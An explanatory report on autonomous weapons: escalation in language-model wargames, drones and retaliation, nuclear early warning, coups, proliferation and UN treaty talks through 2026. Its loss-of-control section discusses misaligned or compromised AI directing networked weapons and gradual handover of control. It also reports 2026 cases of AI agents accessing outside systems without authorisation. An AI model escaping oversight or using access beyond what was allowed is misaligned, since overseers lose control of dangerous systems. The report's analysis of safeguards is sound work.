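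Jensen and colleagues also found that models often contradicted themselves. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. This gap may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias, but two governments could still ask the same model about the same crisis and get advice of unequal aggressiveness, without either knowing what the other had been told.

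### What simulations can show about governments

A simulation can reveal failures nobody had considered and show whether changing one condition, such as a deadline, changes the outcome within the game. It can't show how often real governments would go to war, because players risk nothing and real leaders can delay, consult allies or telephone the enemy. Jensen and colleagues left many such options out of their questions. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation.

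Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. In an earlier experiment that Payne describes, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That result suggests that models should not stand in for leaders when forecasting what leaders will do.

A finding deserves more weight if people and models both produce it. Cancian (2024), in *Confronting Armageddon*, reports on 15 wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the Chinese team's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. This resembles GPT-5.2's behaviour as a deadline approached. But the two results are not fully independent, because language models learn from what people have written about strategy. Rivera and colleagues suspected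 that their models escalated partly because scholars write more about how wars escalate than about how they calm down.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Some evidence suggests that uncrewed weapons could make clashes less dangerous. In October 2015, Türkiye shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Türkiye shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg argues in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that losing a drone causes less anger than losing a crewed aircraft and does less to convince leaders that they must strike back to prevent further attacks.

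The American record fits this argument. When Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of a military strike. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised forces on a large scale.

Historical cases differ in many ways besides the presence of a crew, so Lin-Greenberg also ran seven wargames with 28 participants who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams it was a Predator drone, and for three it was a plane with a crew of four, all of whom died. Everything else was the same. All three crewed-plane teams recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the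 type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of all three strike recommendations coming from the crewed-plane teams would have been 1 in 35. A later survey experiment on military officers supported the result.

This restraint might not hold in every army. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raises the question of how Chinese or Russian officers would respond to losing a drone or a crewed plane. Lin-Greenberg also expects a state to lose patience if it keeps losing drones, particularly if it has few. One of his drone teams threatened to strike after any further attack and planned to escort the next drone with fighter jets, whose crews could then be killed in the next incident.

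A more serious problem with applying the argument to autonomous weapons is that it depends on people deciding how to respond. The participants had half an hour to discuss the lost drone, and several worried about making the conflict worse. If software returns fire within seconds, nobody can first decide that losing a machine isn't worth a war. The drone in the scenario was also unarmed, whereas an armed drone that survives an encounter may go on to kill someone, as happened in RAND's game.

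Uncrewed systems probably make escalation less likely if only machines are lost and people still decide whether to retaliate. Governments can keep that advantage by not automating retaliation. The Belfer Center thinks the risk of escalation makes American leaders unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It expects them to limit autonomous systems to tasks such as collecting intelligence or laying advanced smart mines.

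### Why nuclear weapons raise the stakes

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and only a few of those are rivals. But a clash within one of these few could do more harm than clashes between all the other pairs of states in the world. A government would also have only about half an hour, the flight time of an intercontinental missile, to detect the missile, judge whether the alarm is real and decide whether to launch its own missiles before it loses them.

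In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko gave a false alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, sensed that something was wrong and decided not to alert his superiors. Defense One (2015) contrasts this with the flash crash, in which trading programs interacted too fast for anyone to use such judgement.

Petrov's judgement would be much harder to make during a battle between drones, even with the same equipment. Suppose an early-warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a nuclear attack on a normal day is one in ten million, an alarm has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. Now suppose that autonomous patrols have started a fight and officers think the chance of a nuclear attack that day is one in 1,000. On that estimate, an alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real. The estimate may be far too high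 if neither government intended the fight, but the officers have no quick way to find out.

AI could also frighten governments before any alarm sounds. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND worried that better analysis of sensor data could convince a country that its rival can find and destroy its nuclear weapons. That country might spread out its missiles or let officers launch them with fewer checks, which a rival could mistake for preparation to attack. RAND's own paper adds that AI's perceived abilities matter whether or not they are real. Autonomous drones that hunt for submarines could therefore increase the danger even if they rarely found one.

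The RAND experts also worried that commanders could decide to launch on advice from AI that has received false information, which an enemy could have planted. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the person who makes the final decision may rely on an AI summary whose sources all depend on the same faulty sensor.

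An autonomous munition that searches for radar signals might hit an early-warning radar if its stored list of targets is wrong. The country that lost the radar would be less able to detect incoming missiles and might assume its enemy had attacked the radar on purpose. The commander who launches the munition can reduce this risk by keeping the search area away from such radars, if someone on the staff knows where they are.

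## What changes when using force needs fewer people

Governments have always needed many people to use force, and those people limit what a government can do. A government that loses many soldiers may lose support at home. Soldiers can also refuse an order or tell outsiders what they have seen. Autonomous weapons weaken these limits wherever they take over soldiers' work.

Armies want autonomy partly because it lets them use fewer soldiers. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2016) lists "force multiplication" among autonomy's military advantages, meaning that one soldier can do the work of many.

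Machines have replaced soldiers more slowly than planners hoped. In 2001 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a third of its deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler et al.) calls that timetable overly aggressive. Ukraine wants more armed robots to relieve its outnumbered infantry, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in August 2026 that these efforts had been limited so far.

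### Starting a war

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that a government faces political backlash at home when its soldiers die, and that this discourages it from starting wars. If machines replace the soldiers, a strong state can attack a weak one with less protest at home. Two equally strong states may become more willing to risk small clashes, which can grow into larger ones.

The argument applies even if the weapons work as intended. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the weapons harm no more civilians than soldiers would. Better software would make the problem worse, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers.

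Fewer deaths in each war can therefore mean more deaths overall if wars become more frequent. The figures in this table are invented, and assume that machines reduce the attacker's own losses by 90 per cent and change nothing else:

| Enemy | Attacking force | Attacker's soldiers killed | Other people killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | Soldiers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Equally strong | Mostly machines | 500 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
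| Much weaker | Soldiers | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Much weaker | Mostly machines | 50 | 9,500 | 9,550 |

Wars against an equal enemy would have to become about 82 per cent more frequent before total deaths rose. For wars against a weak enemy, a 5 per cent increase in frequency would be enough, because the attacker's soldiers were a small share of the dead to begin with.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the weapons could also follow the law more consistently than people, because machines feel none of the fear, anger or stress that leads people to commit war crimes (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). If the weapons halved deaths among people other than the attacker's soldiers, wars against a weak enemy would have to become about twice as frequent before total deaths rose. But the UN human rights office documented more than 1,000 civilian deaths from drone strikes in Sudan between January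 and May 2026, according to the Straits Times' *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes': UN*. These deaths show that putting fewer of an attacker's soldiers at risk does not necessarily protect anyone else. The figure covers drones in general, so it doesn't show how autonomous weapons would compare with piloted ones.

No army has yet replaced much of its infantry with autonomous weapons, so nobody has been able to test whether doing so makes leaders readier to start wars. Remotely piloted drones are the closest test case. Lin-Greenberg's wargames support the premise that leaders mind losing machines much less than losing people. However, this could make a government both readier to send drones into danger and less inclined to retaliate when it loses one. The games cannot show which effect is larger, because each one began after the aircraft had been shot down.

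Comparing how often states fight before and after they buy drones would not settle whether drones make them more likely to fight, since a government that expects a war has a reason to buy weapons for it. A fairer comparison would look at similar crises in which one government had drones available and another did not, and count the crises that ended without force as well as the wars.

Recent wars suggest two limits to the argument. Russia has continued its invasion of Ukraine for more than four years despite very heavy losses, so soldiers' deaths do not restrain every government. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, it could use missiles and one-way drones that put no crew at risk. A country with these weapons can already start a war while risking few of its own soldiers' lives. Autonomous weapons would make more difference in operations that still need infantry, such as taking and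 holding a city.

The public might also object to the weapons themselves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a survey from 2020–21 in which about 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons. This opposition could replace some of the political resistance to using force that is lost when casualties fall. But people who oppose the weapons in a survey might accept them if the alternative were sending their own relatives to fight.

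The spread of these weapons could strengthen or weaken the effect. If only the attacker has them, it can attack with fewer losses. If the country under attack also has thousands of cheap munitions, an invader has to expect heavy losses of machines, and of soldiers if it sends any. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that deterrence might make fully autonomous weapons necessary if an aggressive power refused all limits and developed forces that nothing else could counter, though they consider this far from certain.

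Simmons-Edler and colleagues think a defender without such weapons may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians if it cannot kill the attacker's soldiers on the battlefield. The attacker's public would then suffer some of the casualties that the machines were supposed to spare its army.

One proposed remedy is that no army should send autonomous weapons into combat without a significant number of its own people on the same battlefield. This would keep war politically risky for governments, but only by exposing soldiers to dangers that machines could spare them, which a defence minister would find hard to explain to the soldiers' families.

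### Fewer witnesses

Soldiers who see a crime can report it to a superior, a journalist or a court. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that with fewer people on the battlefield, a government can more easily hide war crimes from the public and from its own civilian leaders. It can also run a secret campaign that fewer people know about. Having fewer witnesses can also hide a weapon's poor performance, so leaders may think it works better than it does.

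Machines can also produce better evidence than people, because a drone's video and command log do not depend on a frightened soldier's memory. But the army that fired the weapon holds those records and can keep them secret, while it cannot always stop its staff from talking. Much of what the public knows about the strike on the school in Minab came from officials who talked to reporters.

### Repression and seizure of power

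Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the army to close parliament and clear the crowd outside. Thousands of soldiers have to cooperate. Some will doubt that the order is legal, some may have relatives in the crowd, and if enough refuse, the president fails. A president whose machines can patrol the streets and fire needs far fewer people to cooperate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that weapons that replace soldiers on the ground threaten representative government unless safeguards prevent their tyrannical use.

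A small group could gain control of such machines in several ways. A head of government could order engineers to build systems that obey one person instead of the law. An insider at the manufacturer or in the army could secretly program the machines to start obeying the group on the day of the coup. Or the group could keep the most capable AI for itself, so that its opponents had nothing comparable. General-purpose AI could also do some of the work of planners, intelligence analysts and censors, who would otherwise have to join the plot.

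A smaller group also finds it easier to keep a secret. If each person who knows of a plot has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the risk of exposure depends heavily on how many people have to know:

| People who know | Chance that at least one reveals the plot |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 500 | More than 99.9% |

Real plotters choose people they trust and watch them, so the chance that any one person reveals the plot could be much lower than 2 per cent. The chance would also vary, because an engineer who discovers a hidden loyalty by accident has less reason to keep quiet than someone the plotters recruited. Even so, a plot that needs 20 people is much easier to hide than one that needs 500.

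The need for soldiers does not always protect people, however. Soldiers have carried out many coups and have fired on crowds when ordered to. Machines that obeyed only the lawful chain of command could stop a colonel who tried to overthrow an elected government. Autonomous weapons would therefore tend to help whoever already controls them, making it harder for officers to remove a leader and easier for a leader to stay in office illegally.

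Machines also need people to arm, charge, repair and direct them, and those people can refuse too. At present their refusal would be a serious obstacle for a leader, since most armed drones and robots still need operators. The obstacle will weaken if one technician can look after many machines, because it is easier to choose a few hundred technicians for their loyalty and pay them well than to do the same with an entire army.

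For repression, the kind of weapon matters more than whether it counts as autonomous. A naval gun that shoots down missiles is of no use against a crowd, so the number of states with automatic air defences is a poor guide to how many governments could repress people with machines. Armed ground robots, drones that recognise people and sentry guns are much more relevant, even if they now require an operator's approval to fire, because a government may be able to remove that requirement.

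Domestic use can also begin with policing, long before any coup attempt. In November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opposed both lethal and less-lethal autonomous weapons in police work, according to Anews' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026). He argued that a machine cannot assess whether force is necessary or whether a less harmful alternative exists. A machine that detects a demonstrator moving towards a barrier might fire, even though a police officer could see that the person was trying to leave and let them pass.

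The number of governments with AI-controlled weapons matters because each could turn them on its own population, whatever its neighbours do. As an illustration, suppose each of these governments has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of trying to seize or keep power with the weapons. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then about 5 per cent with 10 such governments and about 22 per cent with 50. In practice, the risk differs greatly between governments, and may be very low in a state with independent courts, a free press and officers trained to refuse illegal orders. But as the weapons become cheaper, more of the buyers will probably be governments that no court or parliament can restrain.

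Suppliers could also influence the outcome. A foreign company or government that controls the software might be able to disable the machines during a coup, but it could also help a leader it favours.

### Armed groups and criminal organisations

Türk also warned that autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations. Anews reports that his office expects weapons that target people to become easier for such groups to get unless states prohibit them. The ICRC writes that autonomous weapons "will proliferate" and that users, including armed groups and criminals, will break the law of armed conflict with them.

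Many governments share the concern. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to adopt a resolution that mentions both a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to "non-State actors", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote is not evidence that any armed group has obtained such a weapon.

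Armed groups such as the Houthis and Islamic State have attacked with drones, but there is no clear evidence that any of the drones selected its own target. The best-known claim of an autonomous attack concerns Libya's civil war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* states that fully autonomous drones were probably first used there in March 2020, when one "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the Turkish Kargu-2, which they say can attack people without an operator's involvement, was deployed in Libya. If both accounts are right, a foreign-made autonomous weapon reached a civil war. But "remotely engaged" could equally describe a drone with an operator, and whoever used the Kargu-2 may not have switched on its autonomous mode.

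Later reports are more cautious. Al-Monitor (2026) wrote in August that, according to experts, nobody had confirmed any use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* likewise reported that such weapons were used against missiles but were not known to have attacked people. Ukraine's claim about the Russian drone that hit a petrol station in July 2026 may change this, but it concerns a state's army. The public evidence therefore supports a warning that armed groups could get these weapons more than a finding that they have them, although a secret transfer could easily go unnoticed.

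An armed group might get an autonomous weapon from a friendly government, steal or capture one, or make one by adding published software to a commercial drone. As more states stockpile these weapons, armed groups have more places to steal them from and more possible sponsors. A treaty could reduce the stockpiles but would do little about software that anyone can already download.

Autonomy would help a group most where jamming protects the target, or where a radio signal could reveal the operator's position. It could also let a few people launch many drones at once. Otherwise a piloted drone may serve the group just as well, because it is cheap and the pilot can adapt to surprises.

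Poor reliability would deter some groups less than it deters an army. A general has to worry that a munition will hit friendly troops, while a group that wants to spread fear in a city may not care who gets hit. But a group that depends on local support, or wants to kill one particular official, has nearly as much reason as an army to avoid mistakes.

### Loss of control to an AI system

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, although the phrase "loss of control" usually suggests that an AI system has taken over. If a faulty update disables a country's air defences during an attack, for example, the government loses control because it can no longer protect its cities, even though no AI system is pursuing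 any plan.

Chin and colleagues also treat control as relative to a person or group. After a successful coup with autonomous weapons, the plotters have taken control from everyone else. Many AI researchers are concerned about a different problem, in which an AI system attacks people against the wishes of everyone involved.

More autonomous weapons on military networks would give a misaligned or compromised AI system more means to do harm. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and compromised if an intruder has changed it or is directing it. The worst outcome would require that the system have access to the network that commands the weapons, that the weapons accept its orders, and that no person be able to stop them. A drone's pilot provides some protection, because the pilot may notice that the drone is flying somewhere it should not.

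*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how armies might gradually remove that protection. In its scenario, people command the drones remotely at first. As AI becomes better at directing large groups, armies hand almost all control to it, and fleets grow to tens of millions of drones. The scenario shows how governments could give up control without deciding to give up all of it. It is not a forecast, and the coordinated drone groups seen in Ukraine have been tiny by comparison.

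Today's target-recognition software could hardly behave this way. It estimates whether an image shows a tank. It has no plan, cannot write programs or send messages, and causes harm mainly when its estimate is wrong. Drones also have little computing power on board. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the computer in the V-Bat, an American drone capable of autonomous swarming, performs 100 trillion operations a second, 1/48 of the 2023 threshold for US export controls. Software for such computers has to be much smaller than the most advanced language models.

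General-purpose agents are AI systems that can plan a task, write code and use other programs to carry it out. An agent can run on computers at a headquarters instead of on a drone. If officers let it assign targets to a networked fleet, its mistakes or unintended goals could affect every drone in the fleet. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want researchers to resist using large general models in autonomous weapons. They add that specialised software is easier to develop and fits existing command systems better, which gives armies a practical reason to prefer it.

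In 2026, AI laboratories' agents accessed outside computer systems without authorisation, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, investigated one such case in August. These incidents suggest that an army should not rely on instructions alone to keep an agent away from weapons. It can also let the agent read sensor data without giving it any technical means of sending commands, though the army would have to test whether that barrier holds. The incidents do not show that any agent has tried to take over a weapon, or that recognition software in a munition could act outside its task.

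Autonomy and network connections create different risks, and an army cannot reduce both just by adding or removing a radio link. After launch, an operator cannot reach a munition that searches for targets without a radio link. Neither can an intruder or a misaligned agent, which would have to alter the munition's software beforehand, for example through an update. A networked swarm is easier for its commander to recall but also easier for an intruder to redirect.

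If more states had such weapons, there would be more networks to protect, some of them with few security staff. An intruder who compromises one system can reach only a small part of the world's weapons if the networks are separate and use different software. But a single intrusion at a supplier could affect dozens of states if they all buy from that company and accept its updates automatically.

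## National policies and international rules on human control

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so how much human control a government keeps over them depends on its own policy and on how it interprets international humanitarian law. In November 2026 states agreed to work on an international instrument until 2028, but they did not agree that it should be legally binding.

### What seven military powers ask of people

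American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgment. Sari (2026) cites the version of 25 January 2023, so the Pentagon has probably not replaced it, though it may have amended it since. The directive is an internal order that a later administration can rewrite without other countries' consent. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that American delegates in 2025 denied that the law itself requires human control and also opposed merging judgment and control into one standard, arguing that states already interpret such terms differently.

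Most of the other states described their positions at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, and the United Nations has published an automatic transcript of it. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm from war. India warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research. China spoke for less than a minute and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

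| State | What it asks of people | Position on new binding rules | General Assembly vote, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate human judgment; human control is not a legal duty in itself | Opposes them | Against |
| Russia | Human control, in forms that each state chooses | Opposes them | Against |
| Israel | Doubts whether control must extend to design, deployment and use alike | Opposes them | Against |
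| China | No specific duty in its September 2026 statement | In 2021, favoured a ban on use only | Abstained |
| India | Has the same doubts as Israel | Wants more deliberation first | Neither against nor abstaining |
| United Kingdom | Praised the agreed report, which requires control and human judgment | Asked for a new mandate, not expressly for a treaty | Neither against nor abstaining |
| France | A human role that depends on the context of use | Open to negotiating an instrument | Neither against nor abstaining |

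All seven states let the experts' report of September 2026, which requires human judgment and control, pass by consensus. They disagree more about who decides whether people have a large enough role than about whether people need one.

A government can adopt a national rule without waiting for its rivals, so the rule still works if other states refuse to join. But each state that acquires the weapons writes its own rules. Austria warned at the same meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". One army may allow a munition to search unattended for thirty minutes while its ally forbids this, and when a state exports the munition, the buyer's soldiers use it under the buyer's policy.

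### How a state can support a ban that covers none of its weapons

A government can sincerely propose and vote for a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up any of its own, if the ban is narrow enough. Suppose the ban covers only weapons that kill, act without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once they are running, attack regardless of the target, and teach themselves new behaviour. Almost no weapon has all five features. Nobody can recall a Harpy after launch, but it attacks only radars and does not learn. An automatic naval gun needs no approval to fire, but its crew can switch it off.

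China's 2018 position paper for the Geneva group listed five features much like these. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counts China among 40 countries calling for new law, but notes that it also limited its support by seeking to ban only the use of the weapons. Under such a ban, a state could still develop, build and store them, and a rival that saw the stockpile would have good reason to build its own.

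The agreed report of September 2026 makes this tactic harder, because its definition is based on what a system can do and does not require the system to be unstoppable or able to learn. That definition may not last, though. Türkiye declared that it reads the definition as descriptive and that it does not prejudge later understandings, which leaves any state free to argue for a narrower definition when drafting of an instrument begins.

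### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Many states that want new rules favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with humanitarian law, and the second would set limits and requirements for all the others. Bruun and colleagues report growing support for this approach but no agreement on which weapons belong in each tier.

The first tier covers very little if one reads it literally, since almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere. A sentry gun that fires at every person it detects might be lawful in a sealed strip of land with no civilians in it. The ICRC therefore wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that directly target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots asks for much the same and would also ban any system that people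 cannot meaningfully control. This table applies the two versions to some familiar cases:

| Weapon | Ban on what cannot be used lawfully | Ban sought by the ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Naval gun that intercepts missiles | Restricted | Restricted |
| Munition that searches for radar signals | Restricted | Restricted |
| Sentry gun that fires at people without an operator | Probably restricted | Banned |
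| Munition that changes its own target profile as it learns | Possibly banned | Banned if its behaviour is unpredictable |

The ICRC's version is more practical when many states hold the weapons, because a soldier, a journalist or a customs officer can understand "no autonomous weapon may target people", whereas lawyers could argue for years about whether a particular gun has any lawful use. It also covers the weapons that would be most useful to a government repressing its own population. Its weakness is that many targets contain people. A munition that targets armoured vehicles also kills their crews, and a government could describe almost any attack on people as an attack on the vehicle or building they were in.

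### The votes in New York

Opponents were able to block progress in Geneva for years because the CCW works by consensus. Its review conference in December 2021 did not agree to open negotiations, and Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, which found little support. The conference agreed only to ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

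Supporters of new rules then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough:

| Resolution on lethal autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The first two rows come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) and the third from Bruun and colleagues. According to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russia opposed the first resolution in committee because it thought the text undermined the Geneva group. The second resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Participants could discuss policing, human rights and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, which the Geneva talks mostly leave aside because they concentrate on the law of armed conflict.

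In December 2025 the United States switched from voting for the resolution to voting against it, and Israel switched from abstaining to voting against. Belarus, Burundi, North Korea and Russia also voted no. Bruun and colleagues think the change of American administration, greater geopolitical tension and objections to the wording all probably contributed. The American shift was smaller than it looks, because in 2024 the United States had vigorously opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations and voted yes only to a text without one. The 2025 text asked the Geneva group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations".

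These votes show states' opinions but are not binding. About 93 per cent of the states that took part in the 2025 vote supported the resolution, but the United States and Russia opposed it and China abstained.

Governments also discussed military AI more broadly, with even looser obligations. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The organisers postponed the third from September 2025 to February 2026, but an independent commission created by the summits still published its guidance in September. Some states told the UN secretary-general that such initiatives were useful but could fragment the rules and undermine more inclusive talks. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, with the United States and Russia again voting against. Summits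 and exchanges can spread good practice to states that have just bought their first systems, but their advice is not binding.

### The experts' report of September 2026

By March 2026, In den Bosch, the chair of the Geneva group, was saying that states would realistically miss the UN secretary-general's deadline for a binding agreement that year (Al-Monitor, 2026). The group still agreed on a report on 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated only the day before, which fits Austria's complaint that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The adopted text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) appeared two days later.

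The report requires control and human judgment, and sets out measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Italy's delegate told the preparatory meeting that people can exercise this judgment and control "directly or indirectly". If indirect control is enough, limits that a commander sets before launch may count as human control, even if nobody watches the weapon in flight.

France, Brazil and Cuba all accepted the report but described its prohibitions very differently. France found them clear. Brazil called them diluted, because the text no longer recognised a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Cuba complained that prohibitions had been eliminated. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye declared before the adoption that it reads every "must" in the text as a reference to duties a state already has, and that it does not regard the text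 as a step towards a treaty. This may partly explain the disagreement, since on that reading the report forbids only what was already illegal for the state in question.

The missing provisions on changes to weapons matter in practice. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep an assurance that only a human can change a system's targets and mission parameters. France listed limits on such changes among the subjects that still needed work, and France and the United States wanted more discussion of how to review weapons after modification. Until states settle this, an army can put a munition through a full legal review, update its recognition software a month later, and disagree with its allies about whether the review is still valid.

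### The conference of November 2026

Governments had to decide what to do with the report at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. Support for negotiations had grown. In September 2025, 42 parties to the convention had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66, just over half of the convention's 128 parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a mandate to finish a treaty within a year.

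The talks ran through the last night and ended early on 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference instead gave the experts two years to elaborate an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. It also relays a Guardian account that Russia drew out the talks to prevent stricter limits. In September, Russia had promised constructive work on a new mandate.

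The experts must now elaborate an instrument, whereas under the 2021 mandate they had to elaborate "possible measures". They also now start from text that every party has accepted. The new mandate is close to what the United States had requested in September, which was several years, more meeting time and detailed legal work. It goes further than a plain extension of the old talks, which Brazil and Switzerland had ruled out.

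Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. Both descriptions are fair, because any party that opposes a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

### Whether a treaty needs the leading powers

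Supporters of a treaty argue that technology is outpacing the talks and that common standards would make the law clearer and easier to enforce. New Zealand stressed the value of lasting, shared obligations. Russia considers existing law sufficient, and India says any framework has to account for the different security threats states face.

Singapore, which shares the hope for binding rules, raised the more difficult objection that a treaty could hardly be effective without the states most capable of developing and operating the weapons. This is right about the rivalry between those states. Promises by Panama and New Zealand not to buy autonomous drones will not lead the United States to remove autonomy from its own.

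It is less convincing about proliferation. Most states that acquire advanced weapons buy them, so a treaty among buyers would shrink the market whatever the main producers do. Members could also agree not to host the weapons, finance them or let them cross their territory. However, the number of signatures would overstate the treaty's effect, because the governments most willing to sign are probably the least likely to misuse the weapons.

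A treaty's coverage also falls faster than its membership when states stay outside, because an encounter is covered only if both states are members. If 25 of the 30 states that own a weapon join, 83 per cent of owners are members, but only 300 of the 435 possible pairs of owners, or 69 per cent, consist of two members. If the five outsiders are large powers whose drones patrol constantly, the treaty could cover well under half of the encounters that might go wrong.

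### What an inspector cannot see

Inspectors can count missile launchers or watch a bomber being cut up, but they cannot see whether a munition needs human approval for each target. That depends on its software, which can differ between munitions that look identical. Inspectors would need to know which software each munition contains, what that software can do, and whether it will be replaced after they leave.

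The first of these problems has a partial solution. A computer can calculate a short code, called a fingerprint, from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. A state could register the fingerprint of its approved software, and inspectors could compare it with the fingerprints of the software in randomly chosen munitions. If 100 of 1,000 munitions contain forbidden software, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time.

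That figure assumes the software is not changed between inspections. If technicians can replace a munition's software in an hour and inspectors have to give a day's notice, the state can install the approved version before the visit and the forbidden one afterwards. The chance of detection then falls from 96 per cent to roughly zero, however many munitions the inspectors examine. Permanent seals or monitoring might help in a warehouse, but they would be hard to maintain on weapons that troops carry into battle.

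Inspectors also can't learn from a fingerprint what the approved software does. They would have to read the code or test it at length, and Türkiye has put on record that the September report does not require states to share source code or training data. Such secrecy is understandable, because an enemy who knows how a program recognises tanks can design better disguises. Frequent updates add to the work. If 30 states each changed their targeting software once a month, inspectors would have 360 new versions to examine every year.

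The capability test in the September report is also difficult to apply because a software update could give many camera-guided munitions the ability to choose targets. If inspectors count only the installed software, a state can follow the rules until it goes to war and then install the update. But counting every capability an update could add would classify a great many ordinary guided weapons as autonomous.

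The United States and India oppose a binding treaty and have suggested more modest measures. The United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons, and India wanted a forum to compare national practice. Such exchanges can help by revealing that a new owner has no procedure for legal review, but they cannot show what its weapons did in a recent attack.

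### Records and limits that a state can adopt alone

Outsiders who cannot inspect the software may still be able to examine a record of what happened. A useful record would contain the software version, the target profile, the search area, the time of launch, and every message between the weapon and its operator. The launching unit would have to keep most of this, because a loitering munition destroys itself and any record on board.

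An army could make its logs harder to falsify, without publishing them, by depositing a digital fingerprint of each day's records with a court or an international body. If investigators later asked about an attack, the army would hand over the original records, which would no longer match the fingerprint if anyone had changed them. This would not prove that the records were accurate when soldiers entered them, and a government could still refuse to release them. Brazil and Mexico regretted that the September report dropped or weakened provisions on traceability, which would have given investigators a stronger basis for requesting records.

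Logs are worth keeping even when rivals keep none. Commanders can use them to check whether a weapon attacked its intended target, and a new owner can use them to learn of failures that the supplier may not have disclosed.

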